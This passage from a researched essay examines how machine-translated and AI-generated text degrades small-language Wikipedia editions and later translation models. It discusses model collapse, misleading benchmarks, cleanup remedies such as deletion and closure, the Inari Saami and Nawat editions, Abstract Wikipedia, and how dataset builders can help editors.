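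Rare words also disappear sooner from a small corpus. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that, in a simple model where each round's output replaces the previous training data, the number of rounds a word survives is roughly proportional to its count in the original data. A word with a frequency of one in 100,000 occurs about four times in a corpus of 400,000 words, the size of the Northern Sámi edition. In a corpus of four billion words, it occurs 40,000 times and would last roughly 10,000 times as long. The problem should be worse in languages like Greenlandic, where many words occur only once.

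Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This is compatible with the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows without limit, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. A halt in improvement might be the bigger worry for English, but a developer in a small language is more likely to run out of text before reaching that point.

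Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will reach low-resource languages first. Writing with AI is cheap everywhere, so the amount of generated text in a language should depend on how many people speak it. The amount of human-written text online depends more on money and access. Generated text would therefore make up a larger share of online text in the languages of poorer communities.

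They acknowledge that their own evidence is thin. They had GPT-2, an old and mainly English model, generate sentences in several languages, and added these to real ones. The languages that GPT-2 predicted worst shifted the most. But the most affected were Swedish and Polish, which both have plenty of text, so the result may mostly reflect GPT-2's weakness in those languages. They also point out that users normally tell a model which language to write in, which may protect small languages from disappearing. They consider it an open question how collapse affects a multilingual model, and most research so far has used theory, controlled datasets or well-resourced languages.

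Unlike the models in these experiments, a machine translator working on Wikipedia doesn't continue its own earlier text. It starts from an article that somebody wrote in another language, so new facts and subjects keep arriving even if the wording becomes less varied. The likely harm is therefore a plainer, more English-sounding version of the language, like Llama's Yiddish, rather than repetitive text like the lists of jackrabbits.

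### Simulations with Wikipedia text

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, tried to estimate how much language models have already changed Wikipedia. They measured how often words that the models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally", appeared in English articles, and compared this with the trend before ChatGPT. By January 2025 the effect was about 1% in some subjects. The estimate varied with the choice of words, and the method would need a separate word list for each language.

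Researchers also simulated what could happen if the effect grew, by having models answer more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about news stories from Wikinews, a sister project of Wikipedia. A search program gave the models relevant passages, as happens when many chatbots look something up. Passages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini worked almost as well as the originals, but those rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly lowered accuracy. In one case, the original story said the French president had raised a question about defending Kharkiv. The rewritten version mentioned France and Britain together, and the model wrongly answered Britain. A newer Gemini model lost less information.

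This matters for small editions because an error can spread without any model being trained on it. A chatbot that looks up a mistranslated planting date can repeat it the same day, and filtering the training data won't prevent that. But Huang and colleagues asked models to revise good English articles. They didn't test translation into a small language, where the loss could be much larger, and they didn't train any new models on the altered text.

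### How a test set can hide a decline

Test scores may not fall even if errors fed back into training data are making machine translation systems worse, because many tests, such as WikiAnn, come from the same kind of text as the training data.

Suppose a developer builds a translation test from an edition in which 26% of the sentences are flawed. A translator that reproduces the edition exactly, mistakes included, scores 100%, while one that makes no mistakes scores 74%. If the flawed share later rises to 40% and the developer updates the test from the new text, the imitator still scores 100% and the correct translator falls to 60%. The test would rank the worse translator higher, and that translator's unchanged score would give no sign that the edition had deteriorated.

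Huang and colleagues showed part of this effect with real systems. They used FLORES, a widely used test built from sentences in the English Wikipedia and their translations. In 11 large languages, they replaced the existing translations with new ones by GPT-4o-mini, and then scored several translators against both versions. Most scores went up, although the translators hadn't changed. In French, the order of two systems reversed:

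| Translator into French | Original test | Test with GPT translations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |
| Helsinki's OPUS model | 88.39 | 89.40 |

The paper labels these as BLEU scores, but they are far higher than BLEU scores normally are, so the label may be wrong. The reversal still shows that the choice of reference translations can determine which system scores higher.

Even carefully made reference translations can favour machine-like text. Google's project trained smaller translation models on the output of its large one, and the smaller models scored 1.1 points higher on average when translating from English. The researchers attribute most of this gain to the test's reference translations, which were translated from English and so contained translationese. A model trained on translations produces more translationese, so its output matches these references more closely.

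Automatic scores can also miss the features that a language is losing. In the Yiddish study, COMET, an automatic estimate of translation quality, correlated only weakly (0.23) with whether a translation used the original's Hebrew-origin words, so a translator could stop using *efsher* altogether with little effect on its score.

To detect a decline, a developer needs a test that doesn't change along with the training data. The Yiddish researchers built one from newspaper and journal texts that native speakers had written in Yiddish, and kept them out of the training corpus. A developer could run the same sentences through each new version of a translator and have speakers compare the outputs without knowing which version is newer. This would show whether the translator is getting worse. No one seems to have done this over several years for any of the languages in Judah's article, so it is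 still an inference that errors in Wikipedia make later translators worse.

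## Repairing an edition or preventing the damage

Filtering improves one developer's copy of an edition. The articles stay online, and the next dump and the next web crawl will collect them again unless somebody deals with them at the source. Wikipedia's editors have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting articles | Fluent speakers with a lot of time | Time spent on every article | Slow progress in Cebuano and Fulfulde |
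| Mass deletion | A list of suspect articles, and administrators | Some good articles go too | Scots and Lombard removed most of the articles in question |
| Restricting the translation tool | Agreement among editors | Fewer good translations | English allows only experienced accounts to publish with it, but anyone can paste text instead |
| Banning AI-written text | Editors who can recognise it | Disputes over wrongly suspected articles | English has had a ban since March 2026 |
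| Closing the edition | A decision by the Language Committee | The language loses its encyclopedia | Greenlandic closed in 2025 |
| Building slowly with fluent speakers | An organisation and steady writers | Years of work, and some wages | About 6,400 checked articles in Inari Saami |

Correcting articles by hand takes a long time. If a fluent speaker needs 15 minutes to correct each article, the American teenager's 20,000 or more Scots articles would take at least 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Six million Cebuano articles would take about 1.5 million hours. A bot could correct faults in the Cebuano templates much faster, but no bot can repair thousands of different mistranslations.

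Deleting an article takes seconds, and administrators can restore it later. Deletion makes most sense when the author didn't know the language, because rewriting such an article takes about as long as writing a new one. But deletion shrinks the edition, and somebody still has to write the replacement.

### Inari Saami: writers first, articles second

Inari Saami is a language of northern Finland. *How do you save a language from extinction?* (Zinna, 2025) reports that only four children spoke it in 1986, when speakers founded the Inari Saami Language Association. In 1997 the association opened a "language nest", a kindergarten where the staff speak only Inari Saami. The nest produced about 40 new speakers in ten years but had only two teachers, so the linguist Marja-Liisa Olthuis set up a course for adults who would use the language at work and teach it. The language now has about 500 speakers.

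The Wikipedia came late in this revival. Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020) reports that seven or eight people built the edition in the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions. One of them, Fabrizio Brecciaroli, had written something for it every day since February 2020. The edition opened in October 2020.

Brecciaroli, an Italian, had never met a Saami person when he began studying the language. He took a five-year online course at the University of Oulu, earned a master's degree, and now edits the association's newspaper. Like the Scots editor, he is a foreigner who wrote much of a small edition, but he learned the language first and works among people who can correct him.

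The association had readers in mind from the start, and its goal was to produce articles that children at the Inari school could use for their assignments (Brecciaroli, 2021, *The Inari Saami Wikipedia*). University students and trainees at a Saami college write some of them as coursework. Wikimedia Norge reported that by 2022 the project had hired two to four young people each summer to write articles, and that teachers had begun asking for particular subjects before their classes needed them. Johansson had hoped that millions of Cebuano articles would attract readers who would then become editors, whereas Inari already had readers who could say what they wanted.

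The edition had 6,050 articles in March 2025, or about 100 a month since February 2020, while Lsjbot averaged roughly 60,000 a month in Cebuano. Judah later put the total at about 6,400 and reported that a fluent speaker copy-edits every article. The Northern Sámi edition has slightly more articles, but software created many of them.

Having someone read each article seems to protect the Inari Saami edition. A lack of translation software doesn't explain the difference, because the University of Tartu in Estonia has built a translator for 23 related languages, including Inari Saami, and anyone could paste its output into the edition.

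This evidence is limited because most of it comes from Brecciaroli and the association. Nobody seems to have published an independent check of the articles or compared models trained with and without them. The project also depends on institutions that took decades to build, so speakers of a language without a similar association can't copy the method quickly. The Inari Saami Language Association's *Inari Saami media* lists a magazine dating from 1988, a newspaper that appears at least three times a week, and a programme that supported 100 writers, alongside a few Wikipedia workshops a year.

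Even a well-run edition may be too small to train a model on. *BYOL* suggests a minimum of five million words. An edition with 6,400 articles would need to average nearly 800 words per article to reach that, and the median German article has 317. Inari Saami text would be more useful for the last stage of adapting an existing model, or for testing how well a model writes. A developer would have to choose between these uses, because a model can't be fairly tested on text it was trained on.

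### Nawat: too early to tell

The Nawat edition is a newer attempt to build a Wikipedia with speakers. In 1932 the government of El Salvador massacred Nawat speakers, and survivors gave up the language to escape persecution. The 2024 census counted 1,135 native speakers.

Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* reports that the edition spent 16 years in the Incubator, dormant for many of them, before winning approval in January 2026. A collective called Timumachtikan Nawat ("We Learn Nawat") revived it. Its members, who include elders, other native speakers and learners, held workshops on translating the site's menus, writing articles and coining words for modern subjects.

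A word for "software" that a workshop agreed on last year may be good Nawat, but few people may use it yet. A model trained on the edition can't distinguish such coinages from established words, so it would help to publish a list of the coinages with the text.

Sourcing is also difficult, because Wikipedia expects articles to cite published material and Nawat speakers have passed down much of their knowledge by word of mouth. The edition has an article on Sixta Pérez García, who wrote the first Nawat dictionary, but many other local subjects will have nothing in Nawat to cite. Writers may have to rely on Spanish sources or leave those subjects out.

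Global Voices reports that the edition has more than 1,000 articles, but Wikimedia's statistics show 266 in December 2026. The larger figure may include other kinds of pages. The edition is less than a year old, and its approval shows that a community exists, not that the articles are good. The Language Committee mainly requires steady activity by several people and a translated interface, which a group of enthusiastic learners could provide.

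### Who may decide

Each edition's editors make most of the decisions. They can delete articles, restrict the translation tool, approve or refuse a bot, and ban AI-written text. If administrators abuse their powers, Wikimedia's stewards can remove them, as they did in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

The Language Committee, a group of linguists and experienced volunteers that had 14 members in 2020, decides whether to close an edition. Under Wikimedia's closing policy, anyone can propose a closure. A public discussion follows, and a member of the committee announces the decision. Inactivity alone isn't enough to justify closing an edition. In the Greenlandic case, the decision on Meta-Wiki was also based on the risk of harm to the language itself.

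The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and makes the software, but it told Judah that keeping bad text out is ultimately the community's responsibility. This is reasonable, because Fulfulde speakers, not an American organisation, should decide what counts as proper Fulfulde, and the Foundation's staff couldn't read most of the editions anyway.

The Foundation can intervene, though. According to Wikimedia, its Board of Trustees approved the closure of its news site, Wikinews, in every language in March 2026. All editions became read-only on 4 May. The Foundation also decides which engines its translation tool offers and what the default limits are. These defaults matter most in editions with nobody to change them.

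### When there is no community

Leaving decisions to the community works only if the edition has an active community. A Wikipedia with a single active administrator can't hold a meaningful vote, and the people most likely to join the discussion are editors of other Wikipedias who don't speak the language.

A serious objection to closures is that outsiders should not shut a language's only encyclopedia, especially when other people have decided in the past what that language is for. A Wikipedia edition also has symbolic value. Meryem Benzemroun, a Moroccan learner who writes for the Nawat edition, told Global Voices that its greatest effect would be to show people that the language is alive and fit for the 21st century. Unlike the Cebuano edition, which had a Philippine community to argue against deleting it, the Greenlandic edition had almost nobody to defend it.

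The reply is that outsiders had also written the encyclopedia. If speakers can't understand most of the articles, keeping them online does nothing for the language's reputation and gives machine translators more nonsense to learn from. After a closure, a new group can still start again in the Incubator.

That way back can be long, as Nawat's 16 years show, and a trial site is less attractive to write for than a real Wikipedia. Closure therefore seems justified only when most of the text is unusable and no group of speakers is willing to take charge. Before deciding, the committee could ask people outside Wikipedia who work with the language every day, such as the language secretariat, newspapers and schools in Greenland. If they didn't respond, that would be better evidence of indifference than an empty discussion page.

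A milder measure would be to keep such an edition open but hold every new article until a fluent speaker approves it. This would keep out new low-quality articles, but it still depends on finding at least one such speaker. If nobody came forward, the old articles would stay as they were.

### Rules on AI-written text

The English edition has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion that lasts about a week. Typical signs are citations to works that don't exist and leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". One reviewer of new articles supported the change because they were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

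In March 2026 the English edition went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, except that editors may use them to copy-edit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

The translation exception is easier to defend in the English edition than elsewhere. That edition has a quarter of a million active users, many of whom can read the French or German original, and machines translate into English better than into most languages. But translation is the main source of AI text in many small editions. If the Fulfulde edition copied the English rule, it would ban other AI text but still allow machine translation, which is the larger problem. A rule suited to a small edition would allow only people who speak the language to use machine translation, and would require a second speaker to read the result.

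Every edition sets its own policy, and nobody seems to have surveyed what the smaller ones have adopted since chatbots appeared. Some had already restricted automatically generated articles, as Lombard did after 2007. A written ban does little without people to enforce it, and detectors make too many mistakes to replace them.

One recent measure doesn't depend on a local community. The visual editor, which lets people edit a page without seeing its formatting codes, now warns anyone who pastes text containing the hidden data that major chatbots attach to their output. The English edition got this warning on 24 September 2026 and all the others on 8 October. The warning will miss text that has lost the hidden data, isn't designed to catch output from Google Translate, and doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Still, many people who damaged small editions meant well, and some of them might have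 stopped if asked whether they could read what they were pasting.

### Abstract Wikipedia

The Foundation is also working on another way to fill small editions. In Abstract Wikipedia, volunteers write an article once, in a form that belongs to no language, and software turns it into sentences in each one. A sentence is stored roughly like this:

place(Pine Lake, lake, Canada)

The three items are entries in Wikidata. Wikifunctions, a library of small programs written by volunteers, supplies the grammar. An English function would produce "Pine Lake is a lake in Canada", and a Cebuano function would produce *Lanaw ang Pine Lake sa Kanada*, the sentence Lsjbot wrote.

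The long-term aim of Abstract Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia's *Abstract Wikipedia naming contest*, is to let any edition, especially a small or medium one, "dramatically increase the number of articles available". Progress has been slow since the Foundation approved the project in 2020. The plan recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track their work, was for a first launch in early 2026 in "local-only form", with the articles on the project's own site and not yet in the language editions. By 27 March the project had 200 content pages.

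In May, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) named the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian editions as ones that might try the articles first. Dagbani is by far the smallest, and dozens of its pages on Ghanaian places already share the same sentence.

By July the plan had met opposition, mainly from English Wikipedia editors. One of them, Qcne, pointed out on Wikifunctions' *Project chat* that the Foundation had expected the first articles in 2023 and now planned to bring them into the language editions within months. Qcne answered the reply that the project was too young to judge with "If it is too early to evaluate, it is too early to ship." Supporters said the critics had misunderstood the project, and the two sides were still arguing in mid-July.

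The design answers some of the objections to template articles. Lsjbot saved finished text, so its articles went out of date and somebody had to run the bot again. Abstract Wikipedia keeps the facts separate from the wording, so a correction to either can reach every article that uses it. Functions can also handle grammar that a fill-in-the-blank template can't. In Greenlandic, a function could apply the rule that turns *Qaqortoq* into *Qaqortormiu*, whereas a machine translator has to predict the form from examples. The Foundation also asked the five communities whether they were interested, but the users who filled the Egyptian Arabic edition never asked its community.

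Another objection is that the articles can contain only what the database and the functions allow, so many will be as thin as the ones Raschka complained about. An error in Wikidata would also spread to every language at once. The project needs fewer speakers than a handwritten edition does, but somebody fluent in Greenlandic still has to write or check the Greenlandic functions, and few people know both the grammar and how to program.

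A deeper question is whether a language-neutral article is possible at all. *WikiLambda the Ultimate* (e mln e and Bayer, 2026) reviews a critical study by Michael Falk of the wikihistories project, whose title calls the software a "search for the perfect language". The wikihistories team's work on Australia gives a concrete reason for doubt, because good grammar can't restore what a database leaves out when it reduces a place to a name and coordinates.

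As training data, this text is as repetitive as Lsjbot's, and its facts are available directly from Wikidata. Developers should check how their copy of an edition treats these articles. If the edition stores only the instructions and generates the text for each reader, a simple script may lose the text when processing a dump, but a web crawl would still collect it.

### What data users can do

Developers who audit an edition often learn things its editors would like to know. When Penedo and colleagues found English words among the Dagbani stopwords, they had in effect found pages that needed translating or deleting. Audit results are most useful to editors as a list of page titles and version numbers, with the reason for suspecting each page and what speakers of the language said about it. Developers can post the list on the edition's discussion page, preferably in the edition's language,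 and leave the decision to its editors. The next developer then doesn't have to pay people to read the same pages.

The most direct way to help is to pay speakers. Copy-editing 1,000 articles at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which would cost $5,000 at $20 an hour. That is very little compared with the cost of training most models. The OKA translations suggest that paying by the hour and using a second reader is safer than setting a target number of articles. The Inari Saami summer jobs are a good example to follow, because the young people were writing for a school that wanted the articles.

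Developers should never publish a model's output in an edition to create more training data. The text would come back in the next dump without a label, and the edition's few editors would have to clean it up.

A dataset made from an edition should give the dump date and the cleaning program, as well as each article's page ID, revision ID and likely origin, such as template, translation or unknown. These details take up little space and make later repairs possible.

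Deleting an article from Wikipedia, as the Scots editors did, does not remove it from dumps that people have already downloaded. Wikimedia publishes a log of deletions, so a developer with page IDs can find which articles in an old copy have since been deleted. Not every deletion indicates bad language, because editors also delete pages for copyright and other unrelated reasons. The log doesn't include rewritten articles, so the developer should also compare the old revision IDs with the current ones.

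A model that has already trained on the text is harder to correct. The developer can train it further on better text, as Alabi and colleagues did for Yorùbá, or train a new one on the repaired copy. Dataset publishers can at least tell users about a large clean-up and release a new version, so fewer people start from the old one.
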